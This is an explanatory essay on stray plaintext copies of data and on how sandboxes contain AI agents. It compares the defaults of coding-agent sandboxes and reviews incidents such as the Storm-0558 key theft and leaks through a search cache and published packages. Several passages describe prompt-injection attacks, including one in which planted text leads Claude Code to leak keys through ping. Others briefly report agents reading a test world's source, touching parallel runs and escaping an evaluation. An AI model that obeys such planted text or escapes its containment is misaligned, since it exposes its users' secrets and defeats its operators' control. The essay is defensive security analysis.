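# Stray plaintext copies of data and the containment of capable AI agents

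## What a sandbox limits and what counts as a stray copy

A stray copy is a duplicate of sensitive data that sits outside the system meant to protect the data and that nobody keeps track of. It is a stray plaintext copy if anyone who obtains it can read it. Such copies are an old concern in computer security, but they have new importance because companies now let AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, work among their files, and rely on restricted environments called sandboxes to limit what the agents can do.

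Suppose a retailer keeps its customer records in a database. Staff need a password and a code from their phone to open it, and only six of them may see home addresses. In March, someone in marketing exports the address table to a spreadsheet for a mailing and saves it in a shared folder. The spreadsheet is still there in October, when the company sets an agent to work tidying marketing documents. The administrator gives the agent access to the shared folder but not to the database. The agent can now read every customer's home address by opening the spreadsheet, even though the database's controls and the sandbox both work.

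### What an agent does and what a sandbox restricts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's short definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A surrounding program, the runtime, sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model answers with text. If the text includes a tool request, such as one to open a file, the runtime opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches a set number of rounds.

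An agent routinely copies data as it works, because whatever a tool returns goes into the conversation. Pirch and colleagues note that session histories, tool outputs and log files can hold sensitive information even when the user never sees it.

The tool with the widest powers is usually the shell, which runs typed commands. One command can load a script and start other programs, so nobody can reliably predict its effects by reading it, as Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh*. The paper describes a shell for agents that the group, mostly at Microsoft, designed. An operator can ask a person to approve each command, but people tire of this. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of requests, and paid less attention to each one the more they saw.

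A sandbox instead fixes in advance what the agent's programs can touch. It limits file access by showing those programs only part of the disk. In one Anthropic product, the user picks a folder and the programs cannot see the rest of the computer. A sandbox limits network access by listing the addresses the programs may contact. It can also limit system functions, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as to start another program or pass a message to one already running. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that enforces such limits along with rules on files and network access. A sandbox can also keep out credentials, meaning passwords, tokens, keys and anything else a system accepts as proof of the right to act. Pirch and colleagues recommend that a sandboxed component have no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them.

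*Is this machine playing?* (2026) places agents in simulated worlds. In early runs without a sandbox, agents read the source code that defined the world, and some came across parallel runs and started interacting with them. The researchers then gave each agent its own view of the files and no network access beyond the world itself.

The aim is containment, which means keeping an agent's access and effects within the limits its operator intended. The retailer's administrator intended to keep home addresses from the agent, so containment has failed even though the sandbox still works.

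Operators are supposed to choose the limits by the principle of least privilege. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), a manual from the US National Computer Security Center, defines this as granting the most restrictive set of privileges that the authorised tasks need. Someone can work out those privileges once for ordinary software, but not for an agent, which has no fixed program to examine. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, but nobody can know this until the user types the request.

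The limits also have to hold when someone else is influencing the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to compare published work with the user's own confidential project. One of the papers the agent downloads contains a hidden instruction to install a package that sends the project's design document to the attacker. Training makes these attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate the risk. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of such attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate was about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts.

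### Places and information

A sandbox's limits all apply to places, such as a folder, a network address, a function, or an account that a key opens. The retailer's sandbox has a rule about the marketing folder but none about home addresses. Most access control likewise attaches permissions to containers of information. Jordan defines an object, the thing to which permissions attach, as "a passive entity that contains or receives information", and adds that access to the object potentially implies access to the information inside.

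*Assessment of Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2006), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the consequence with two users. Ann lets Bob read a file, and Bob copies the contents into a file of his own. Like the marketing spreadsheet, Bob's file is a copy that the original's permissions don't cover, so he can let anybody read it without Ann's knowledge, even though her permissions are unchanged. Jordan had already noted that revoking a user's access to the original does nothing about a copy the user has made, though the copy won't include later changes.

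Military systems dealt with this by labelling. A central authority assigns levels to files and users, and a program running at the level Secret cannot write into a file with the lower label Confidential, so the copy never comes into being at the lower level. Kim and colleagues bring a more flexible relative of the idea, information-flow control, to agents. Each file or network source carries a label, for instance the set of people who may read it. While a command runs, Flowsh combines the labels of everything the command has read, and it attaches the result to whatever the command writes. Combining sets of readers means taking their intersection. If one document is open to A, B and C and another to B, C and D, then the readers of anything derived from both are

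{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A copy that the agent makes therefore keeps the original's restrictions wherever the agent puts it. By contrast, Christodorescu and colleagues describe ordinary access control as a gate that can only allow or deny access. An agent that uploads software to a server needs the server's key, so the gate has to allow access to it, and after that the gate doesn't limit where the key goes.

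Labels help only once labelling begins. Flowsh gives every file without a stored label the same default. The March export came from other software months earlier, so it would get the same label as the lunch menu next to it. A strict default would protect the addresses but also restrict every harmless file in the folder, while a lax one would leave the addresses unprotected. Either way, the agent could still read the spreadsheet, because the label controls only where the contents may go next.

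### Lampson's confinement problem

The question of what a restricted program can give away goes back to Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The paper considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service might do its job perfectly and also pass the data to the program's owner. A leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer because it generally leaves the customer no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot leak the data.

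Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones. The service can write the data into a file in its owner's directory, or send a message to another program that its owner controls. Less obvious ones include encoding data in the bill for its work, or opening and closing files in a pattern that another program reads as ones and zeros. The service can also vary the load on the machine, so that a program running alongside picks up the signal from changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning a channel never meant to carry information. Forbidding the service to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but he judged that rule "quite impractical". His workable version requires any program the service calls to be either trusted or confined as well.

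The note more or less assumes that a cautious customer grants access only to the items the service needs, and Lampson thought designers already knew how to enforce such a grant well enough. Stray copies undermine the assumption about the customer, because even a cautious one, like the retailer's administrator, can grant access to a folder without knowing what is in it. The agent has then read the addresses even if it leaks nothing, and if it does leak, it can reveal more than its operator supposes.

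### Defining the copy

The authoritative store for a set of data is the system where an organisation intends to keep and protect it. The organisation's decision makes the store authoritative, and the store need not have any distinguishing technical feature. For the retailer's customer records it is the database, and for passwords it is normally a vault, a program designed to hold secrets.

A copy is anything outside the authoritative store that holds the same content, or enough of it to reveal what the store protects. It is stray if it lacks the store's protection and nobody is tracking it. A copy is tracked if it is on an inventory and someone is responsible for guarding or deleting it. The CISO Council's *Federal Zero Trust Data Security Guide* (2024) puts this work first: US federal agencies must start by locating, inventorying, categorizing and labeling their sensitive data.

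Several definitions of *plaintext* in NIST's glossary of security terms amount to data that a reader can understand without decrypting it. For containment, it is more useful to also count encrypted data as plaintext if whoever obtains it can get the key.

Data sprawl is the build-up of copies across an organisation's systems, suppliers and staff devices. ITPro's *How can businesses handle data sprawl?* attributes the problem more to lack of visibility than to volume. It quotes Brent Ellis of the research firm Forrester, who says sensitive data may end up on staff devices, in cloud storage with misconfigured security, or in poorly protected transaction systems. TechRadar's *How AI resurrected an unsolved security problem* observes that AI tools add to the sprawl by creating new versions of documents, and that each exchange with them leaves logs and other by-products.

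### Flaws, wrong permissions and second routes

An agent can also reach protected data without a stray copy, through a software flaw, a wrong permission or a second route to the original. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the rules forbid. Flaws are common in this field. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical, in the open-source agent OpenClaw in the roughly six months after its release in November 2025. A wrong permission is a rule that somebody set badly, as when an administrator gives the marketing agent's account read access to the customer database. Symbolic links, which are file names that point to another location, can create a second route, and Anthropic warns about them. A link inside an allowed folder can point outside it, and a sandbox that checks the path before it follows the link will let the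 agent through.

To tell these apart from a stray copy, imagine blanking out the original and looking at what the agent can still read.

| Situation | What the agent can read once the original is blank | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Nothing | Patch the program |
| Wrong permission on the original | Nothing | Correct the permission |
| Second route into the original | Nothing | Close the route |
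| Stray copy | Everything the copy holds | Delete the copy, or protect and track it |

File systems make much the same distinction. Flowsh stores its labels with the inode, the internal record that identifies a file regardless of its name, so two paths to one file share a label. A separate copy has its own inode.

A real case can involve both a stray copy and a wrongly set permission. For example, a forgotten export of a database might sit in cloud storage that someone mistakenly left open to the public. This counts as a stray copy, since no change to the database's own permissions would protect the export.

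### Hard cases

An encrypted backup counts as plaintext here if the agent can also get the key, although NIST's definition excludes encrypted data wherever the key is. When the key is in the same folder as the backup, the encryption stops only a reader who gets one file without the other. An agent with access to the folder gets both, and any agent with a shell can easily run a decryption command. If the key is in a vault that the agent cannot open, the backup does not count as plaintext. The same file can therefore be plaintext to the backup administrator's agent but not to the marketing department's agent.

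A log of 40,000 lines may contain a single password because a program once recorded a failed login in full. The vault is the password's authoritative store, and the log line is a stray copy. The other lines are harmless, so nobody had much reason to guard the file. The harm this copy can do depends on what the password gives access to.

In Flowsh, whatever a command writes inherits the restrictions of everything the command read, so a summary of a confidential document would be restricted even if it repeated none of the document's sentences. This rule is safe but broad, because it would also restrict a note saying only that the document has twelve pages. Christodorescu and colleagues warn of "label explosion", where every item ends up with every label and the labels become useless. Content is a better guide to what counts as a copy. A summary of a merger plan that gives the price reveals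 what the store was protecting, but one that says only that the board met on Tuesday does not, unless the meeting was itself the secret.

A search index lists which words occur in which documents, often with extracts to show beside the results. It is a copy, though few people think of it as one, and it can keep the text of a deleted document until the next rebuild. The index is not stray if the search tool checks each user's permission on the original before showing a result and the people responsible for the documents know about the index. But if the index is also stored as ordinary files in a folder the agent can open, the agent can bypass those checks, and if nobody has listed those files, they are a stray copy.

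An encrypted backup is not a stray copy if its key is stored elsewhere and the inventory lists it with a deletion date. Even if its inventory entry is lost, an agent that finds the file can't read it as long as the key stays out of reach. A spreadsheet in an open folder is also not stray by this definition if the security team has it on its list, because somebody is in a position to remove it. Until somebody does, though, an agent can read it as easily as a stray copy.

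## What agents can read inside common sandboxes

A forgotten spreadsheet is a problem for containment only if the agent can open it. Whether it can depends on the folders the sandbox exposes, the settings and logins the agent's programs inherit, the network addresses those programs may contact, and the services connected to the agent. If the operator doesn't configure one of these, the sandbox maker's default applies.

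### Folders, variables and logins

Some sandboxes, such as virtual machines (simulated computers), have their own disk. To let an agent work on a project there, the operator mounts the project's folder, which makes it appear on the sandbox's disk. Docker's sandbox mounts the current folder unless the user names another, and the agent can then read, change or delete everything in it, including hidden files. Many software projects keep the program's passwords and keys in a hidden file called .env, so an agent with access to the folder can read those too.

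Other sandboxes run directly on a person's computer. The whole disk is already there, and rules take parts of it away.

Environment variables are named values that a program receives from whatever started it. Developers often put keys in them to keep the keys out of the code. Every command the agent runs inherits the variables, and one short command prints them all. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can list variables to remove before each sandboxed command. There is no built-in list, so any variable the user doesn't list stays readable. Codex cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, has a stricter default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, secrets are available during software installation, and the system removes them before the agent starts.

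Logins leave credentials on the disk as well. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists what coding agents typically inherit from a developer: an SSH key for logging in to other machines, a GitHub access token, a saved profile for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing software packages. Anyone who gets hold of one of these can use it from any machine.

Some tools forward access without copying the credential. A developer who connects to a remote machine can let programs there use an SSH key that stays on their laptop. An agent on the remote machine can also use the key while the connection lasts, even though a search of that machine's disk would not find it.

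### Network addresses and connected services

Network access can let an agent read more. If the agent can contact an internal wiki, it can read whatever the wiki shows to anyone on the company network. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks the private addresses that internal servers normally use, according to its *sandbox.json reference*. Claude Code will connect to an internal server once somebody has approved the server's name.

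The network rules also determine whether data can leave. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any sandbox with outbound access can leak whatever the agent can read. A short list of permitted addresses gives less protection than it seems to if it includes a site where anyone can open an account. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out. Programmers download from it constantly, and it is on Cursor's default list.

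Data can also leave through a command that isn't treated as a way to send it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack in which a hidden instruction made Claude Code read keys from a .env file and then run ping, a command for testing connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping. The keys were sent out as part of the server name that ping tried to look up.

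Connected services mostly fall outside the sandbox. Many agents reach mail, document stores and issue trackers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a small program called an MCP server passes the agent's requests to the service. In Claude Code, MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. Codex's file and network rules don't cover them either, according to OpenAI's *Permissions* as of July 2026. An agent can therefore still read the company's mail after an operator cuts off all network access from the shell. What it can read there depends on the account the connection uses.

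### Default rules in three coding agents

The table compares the defaults for agents that run on the user's own computer. Anthropic's guide to the Claude Code sandbox is undated but mentions versions up to 2.1.285. For Codex, the fullest account is Wiesen's OpenAI post, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) dates that post to 13 May 2026. Cursor's *Run Modes* records changes up to version 3.23 (1 October 2026).

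| Agent | Version or date | Can read | Can write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | Up to 2.1.285 | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and any the user adds | No addresses until approved |
| Codex | May–June 2026 | "Almost anywhere" | The project folder and temporary folders | Off |
| Cursor | 3.23, 1 October 2026 | Files inside and outside the project, without asking | The project folder and temporary folders | A built-in list of sites that programmers use |

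All three restrict writing much more tightly than reading. In Zed, another code editor with an agent, terminal commands can also read most of the disk but write only inside open projects.

The Claude Code row describes the product with its sandbox turned on, though it is off by default. The sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's separate tool for reading files, so a sandbox rule that hides a folder from the shell doesn't hide it from that tool. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the user or a second AI model decides whether to allow the retry, or it runs without any check. Cursor also allows retries outside the sandbox, and a second model reviews them.

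GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on a machine at GitHub, so it can't read the user's disk. GitHub's undated guide describes a firewall that is on by default and lets the agent download software packages from common sources. The firewall doesn't apply to MCP servers, and GitHub cautions that a sophisticated attack may get around it.

### Why reading stays open

Wiesen's account of the Windows sandbox shows that OpenAI deliberately gave Codex broad read access. Codex runs whatever a developer runs, including compilers, package managers and version control, and nobody can list in advance every file these will need. Wiesen's team rejected Windows' own sandbox, AppContainer, because it suits programs whose access needs are known in advance. The team also rejected a throwaway virtual machine, which would have been a stronger barrier, partly because Codex had to work with the user's actual files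 and tools.

The design OpenAI chose runs the agent's commands under a separate user account. Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's profile folder, where most personal files are, so at first the new account couldn't read the developer's files. OpenAI added a setup step that gives the account permission to read the developer's profile, because the sandbox was supposed to have the same read access as the developer.

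Commands run with what Windows calls a write-restricted token, which adds a second check when a program tries to change a file but not when it reads one. Both the account and at least one identity on a short list need permission to make the change. The list includes an identity that exists only for the sandbox. OpenAI gives that identity write permission in the project folder but removes it for sensitive subfolders.

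There is good reason to restrict writing more tightly than reading. An agent that can change the file a shell loads at startup can plant a command that later runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. But if the agent can read widely, secrecy depends almost entirely on the network rules that keep data from leaving the machine, and those rules have gaps. Some data also leaves in normal use. Anthropic notes that the files Claude reads go to its own servers or another provider's, with or without a sandbox, because the model runs there.

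Users can restrict what sandboxed commands can read. Claude Code has a setting that blocks them from reading personal files outside the working folders. In Codex, a beta feature lets the user block reads of the whole disk except the project and the folders that common tools need. Cursor added a comparable mode in version 3.23. By default, its sandbox lets commands read the whole .ssh folder, where SSH keys are usually stored, but in the new mode the only file they can read there is the list of known servers.

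A boundary around the project hides stray copies elsewhere on the disk, even if nobody knows about them. It doesn't hide copies inside the project, which the user has to identify. One of OpenAI's examples is a rule that hides every file whose name ends in .env, but the agent can still read a backup saved as .env.old.

### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is access that a program has because of the account and machine it runs on and the programs it runs beside, rather than because someone granted it for the task. Most software has always worked this way. A word processor can open every file that its user can, although it needs only the document on the screen. Wiesen writes that Codex also runs with a real user's permissions by default, which is why it needs a sandbox.

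A small experiment shows how much ambient authority can differ from what the operator set up. In *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, Huang describes running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, in February 2026. Huang gave the agent a GitHub token for a single repository (a project's store of files) and turned off SSH key forwarding. To test these restrictions, Huang asked the agent to copy a different, private repository. The attempt failed, as it should have.

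Huang then connected to the same machine with the code editor VS Code, for unrelated work, and repeated the request. This time the agent copied the repository and listed its files, including INTERNAL_ONLY.md. Neither the token nor the configuration had changed. While connected, VS Code kept open a local channel that let any program running under the same user account use Huang's GitHub login. When Huang disconnected, the agent lost access again.

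This is one person's test on one machine, but the cause is an ordinary convenience feature, and Huang points out that cloud command-line tools and other developer tools pass on logins in similar ways. Scanning the Raspberry Pi for stray keys wouldn't have revealed the problem, and a list of the agent's permissions would have revealed it only if somebody had made the list while the editor was connected. A sandbox that blocks local channels between programs would have helped. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox blocks them only if the user has installed an optional filter.

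### Why least privilege is hard to apply

The obvious remedy, giving each agent only what its task needs, is difficult to apply. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example in which a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools. If the user logs in with the older kind of GitHub token and gives it the usual permission for repositories, the assistant gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can make changes.

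A token that could only read the one repository would fit the task exactly. But then the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which means changing code, and the next task may involve another repository. The operator can either grant enough access for all these tasks at the start or have the agent ask each time, but people approve nearly every request.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu et al.) points out that a task can change while the agent works, so even permissions worked out from the user's request may not fit for long. For example, the user who asked for a comment on an issue may then ask for a summary of it. Clearing the conversation and working out the permissions again would be secure, but the agent would lose everything it had learned. If the conversation stays, the system has to decide on new permissions while the conversation still contains text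 from strangers, some of which may have been written to influence that decision.

Agents can't be relied on to use only the access they need, either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. People and ordinary software don't do much better. The paper also cites one company's analysis of cloud accounts, in which users and programs exercised only 1% of the permissions they held. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving each agent very little access at first and deducting any additional access from a limited budget, with the extra access expiring automatically. Nobody has yet shown how well this works.

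These difficulties arise because the agent is general-purpose. When an agent has one known task, its operator can list what the task needs and leave everything else out of the sandbox.

### An evaluation on a fresh machine

Researchers who test an AI model can come close to this by creating a new virtual machine, installing the tools and the test task, letting the agent work and then deleting the machine. The agent may be able to read the entire disk, but the disk has no company data on it. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options it compares. Its cloud sessions for Claude Code are similar, except that they contain the user's code. The user's GitHub token stays outside the machine, with a credential broker.

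The protection depends on the machine being fresh. Somebody may have built it from the disk of a machine already in use, or mounted a shared folder for convenience. OpenAI's example container for Codex keeps command history between sessions, and people sometimes type passwords into commands. A virtual machine in the cloud may also be able to get credentials for the cloud account it runs in by contacting a special local address. Cursor blocks that address by default, but a home-made test environment may not. Services that the machine shares with others are another weak point. In one incident, OpenAI's agents used shared infrastructure to escape an internal evaluation.

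### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

An agent on a laptop runs among years of accumulated files. With the default read rules, it can open the downloads folder, old projects, local copies of shared drives and files where other tools have saved logins. If one of the retailer's developers downloaded the March address export to test a mailing program, an agent fixing bugs in a different program on the same laptop can read the export.

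The developer is often the only person who could know about a stray plaintext copy, and has probably forgotten it. The company's administrators can enforce a sandbox and lock its settings, but they can't easily write a rule for each stray copy on each laptop. They can require the narrower read mode, but this causes more interruptions when a tool needs something outside the project.

### An office assistant with an employee's permissions

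Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from a company's mail, chats and documents. When an employee asks something, it searches the material that the employee has permission to open and passes relevant extracts to an AI model, which writes the answer. The search is not limited to a project folder, so one question can draw on anything in the company that the employee can open.

Employees can usually open far more files than they know about. Suppose someone saves a spreadsheet of customer records and shares the folder with the whole company, because that is quicker than naming the two colleagues who need it. Nobody else looks there for months. Then a warehouse worker asks the AI assistant about a delivery to one of those customers, and the answer includes the customer's home address and a link to the spreadsheet.

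The assistant showed the worker only what the worker could already open. The spreadsheet was a stray copy, shared too widely, before anyone installed Copilot. But until then, people had to know where it was or happen to look for it, which in practice kept most of them out. A search that runs with every question removes this accidental protection. It also gives attackers a target, since an assistant that reads incoming mail can read a prompt injection in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes among its eleven cases an attack that extracted data through Microsoft Copilot, and classes it partly as a failure of least privilege.

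Companies can further limit Copilot by labelling items as confidential and setting a rule that keeps it from using them. In early 2026, a software fault caused Copilot to summarise messages in users' Sent and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Users were reading summaries of their own mail, so the fault didn't in itself show anybody a colleague's messages, but it did put confidential text into an AI system that the company had meant to keep it out of. Employees' permissions couldn't prevent this, because people always have permission to read their own mail. Copies also build up unnoticed in these two folders, because Sent keeps every attachment an employee has mailed and Drafts can hold text that its author decided not to send.

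## Copies left by caches, logs and published packages

People leave copies in their Sent folders when they email attachments. Software also makes by-product copies while doing something else, such as speeding up a website or recording an error. Because nobody decided to make these copies, they seldom appear on an inventory.

### How the copies come about

Suppose one of the retailer's support staff opens a customer's record on an internal website. The website checks the employee's permission, reads the record from the database and builds a page with the customer's name and address. To save work next time, it may keep the page in a cache, a temporary store of recent results. The cached page is in plaintext so that a browser can display it. If an administrator withdraws the employee's permission five minutes later, the database will refuse new requests, but the page stays in the cache until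 it expires. An agent that can open the cache's files can read the page without contacting the database. Caches can also hold keys, as one at OpenAI did.

If the website's program crashes, the operating system may save the program's memory to a file called a crash dump, so that engineers can find the fault. Programs normally have to decrypt data before they can work on it, so the dump can contain readable records and the keys that protect them. Some software removes secrets from a dump, but only the ones it recognises. Engineers then often move the file to a shared machine with better debugging tools.

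Logs collect plaintext more gradually. A developer tracing a fault in the address form might set the program to record every submitted form in full. Another program forwards the log to a central system that the whole support team can search. The forms already recorded stay in the log after the developer fixes the fault and turns the setting off.

A search index gets its text from a program that reads every document, usually through an account with very broad access. Some indexes also record who could open each document at the time, and use that list until the program next reads the document. A screenshot captures whatever is on the screen after permission checks and decryption. A build artefact is a file that programming tools produce while turning source code into a finished product, and it can contain the source code or settings with keys in them.

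In each case, later changes to the original's permissions don't affect the copy. If the copy contains a password, the company can make it worthless by changing the password, but it can't do the same for a customer's home address.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In 2023, Microsoft attributed a major theft to a by-product copy, but it withdrew part of that explanation six months later. The theft gave Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group that investigators link to China, access to the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined serious incidents. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

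The group had stolen a signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token and signs it with a secret key, and the mail system accepts any token with a valid signature. Whoever holds the key can therefore make a token for any user without knowing a password. The stolen key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts. The mail system also accepted tokens signed with it for government and business accounts, because its developers wrongly assumed that shared software checked which kind of account a key was for.

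Microsoft kept its signing keys on an isolated network. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) describes how one of them might have been stolen. In April 2021 the signing system crashed and produced a crash dump. The dump should have left out the key, but a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of events, allowed it in. Staff believed the file was harmless and moved it to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. An automated scan for credentials missed the key. The hacking group Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

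On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the isolated network, not whether the key could be in it. The original post had also described moving dumps out as standard practice, but Microsoft meant only that nothing prohibited it at the time. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that a mistake had let the key out and that the group had found it through the engineer's account.

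The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group got the key. The company had only theorised that the crash-dump route was technically possible. It had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was created and that the attacker had a quantum computer. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that the September post was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only four months later, after repeated questions from the board.

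The evidence for an earlier break-in is better. Between April and August 2021, Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network, where it looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft believes the group had compromised an engineer's computer at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought that company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, and the group captured a token from the compromised machine. Microsoft suspects this intrusion is connected to the 2023 theft because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, but it has no direct evidence of a connection.

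A stray copy would explain how a group known to have been on the corporate network got a key from an isolated system, and Microsoft found no sign of a break-in to the identity system. But nobody has found such a copy, so this is not a documented case of a breach through one. The missing logs make the question hard to settle. Logs are also by-product copies, so a company that deletes them early has fewer copies that could be stolen but is less likely to learn how a theft happened.

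The stolen key would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on schedule, regardless of how the group obtained it. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. Later that year it stopped replacing consumer signing keys altogether, after the manual process contributed to a major outage, and it had no alert for aging keys. When Microsoft invalidated the key in June 2023, the group went back to phishing for logins.

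### Private repositories in a search cache

The evidence for copies in Bing's cache is much stronger, because researchers retrieved them. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how the firm, which sells security for AI systems, investigated a claim that OpenAI was exposing private GitHub repositories. The repository behind the claim had once been public. Lasso found that one of its own had also been public briefly by mistake, and that Bing had indexed it. By then, GitHub returned an error to anyone without permission to view it. ChatGPT, which used Bing for searches, sometimes gave answers indicating that the repository existed, but none of its contents. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot returned data from it, apparently from a snapshot in Bing's cache.

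To find out how common this was, the researchers used a public archive of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at any point in 2024. They then tried to open each one on GitHub. If GitHub reported a repository as missing, meaning its owner had deleted it or made it private, they searched Bing for cached pages and scanned those for secrets.

They recovered material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft. The material contained more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets, as well as the names of over 100 internal software packages. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names and hope that the company's tools download it instead of the real one.

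The larger numbers overstate the harm somewhat. Any repository that had been public and then disappeared could be counted, including one that its owner had published deliberately and later deleted as obsolete. Even if each of the roughly 300 secrets came from a different repository, only about one repository in 70 contained any. Still, a single working key can be enough to cause harm, and Lasso's press release (2025) says that some of the credentials allowed unauthorised access to company systems.

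Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it as low severity and considered the caching acceptable, but by January 2025 it had removed the links to cached pages and closed the web address that served them. This ended public access to the copies but did not delete them, and Copilot could still read them. When the researchers later asked Copilot about software that GitHub had removed following legal action by Microsoft, it returned the code.

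Lasso's account concerns a chatbot that looked up stored pages, which is easily confused with an AI model memorising its training data. A summary by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, attributed the finding to the training of GitHub's own Copilot, a different product. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can delete a cached page much more easily than it can remove something from a trained model. Training data can contain stray copies too. According to the same summary, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages often used to train models, contains many keys and other secrets.

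The repositories' new permissions worked correctly on GitHub, but an agent with no GitHub login could still have obtained the code if its sandbox let it query a search service with access to the cache.

### Anthropic's two leaks in March 2026

Anthropic exposed unpublished material twice within a week. Nolan (2026) reported the first leak in Fortune on 26 March, in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. It came from the system that stored files for Anthropic's website, where every file staff uploaded was public unless somebody marked it private. The website displayed only published material, but anyone who knew how to query the storage system could request the rest without logging in.

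Alexandre Pauwels, a University of Cambridge security researcher who examined the files for Fortune, estimated that close to 3,000 of them were unpublished. Many were leftover images and logos, but they also included a draft announcement of an unreleased model, details of a private retreat for chief executives, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system and said its AI tools had played no part. It blocked access after Fortune contacted it.

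Some of these files may not have been stray copies. An announcement that staff wrote in the website's system would be an original with the wrong permission, while a retreat document that the company kept elsewhere and someone uploaded would be a copy. The reporting doesn't establish where each file came from, but the public-by-default setting exposed them all in the same way. Nolan adds that coding agents make such files easier to find, because they can write scripts that search a whole store and work out how its files are named.

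The second leak is a clearer example of a by-product copy. Before releasing a program, companies often run its source code through a tool that compresses it into a form people can hardly read. The tool can also produce a source map, a file that connects the compressed code to the original so that developers can trace errors. Customers don't need this file. Apple made a similar mistake in late 2025, when it left debugging files active on its redesigned App Store site, which let anyone with a browser read the site's code.

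At the end of March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map in the package. The map pointed to an archive of the program's source code, according to HKU's *Claude's code* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* recounts that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed the map and published the code, which ran to more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub.

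To remove those copies, Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository and nearly 100 named copies of it. Ars Technica reported that GitHub acted against a network of 8,100 repositories, including many legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had chosen to make public. GitHub later restored the legitimate copies, but the leaked code continued to spread.

Anthropic said that the leak contained no customer data or credentials and was a packaging mistake, not a security breach. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who thought it was not a disaster, because skilled people can usually reconstruct the code of a program that runs on their own computers. But the code included Anthropic's instructions to the model and the design of the software around it. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that this software also contains guardrails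 on the model's behaviour, and that details of how the systems work could help attackers get around the safeguards. A leak can therefore weaken containment even if it reveals no customer records.

Nolan reports a similar, earlier exposure of Claude Code in February 2025, after which Anthropic withdrew the software. Withdrawing a package deals with only that copy, and the same release process could include the source code again.

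### Copies that agents make

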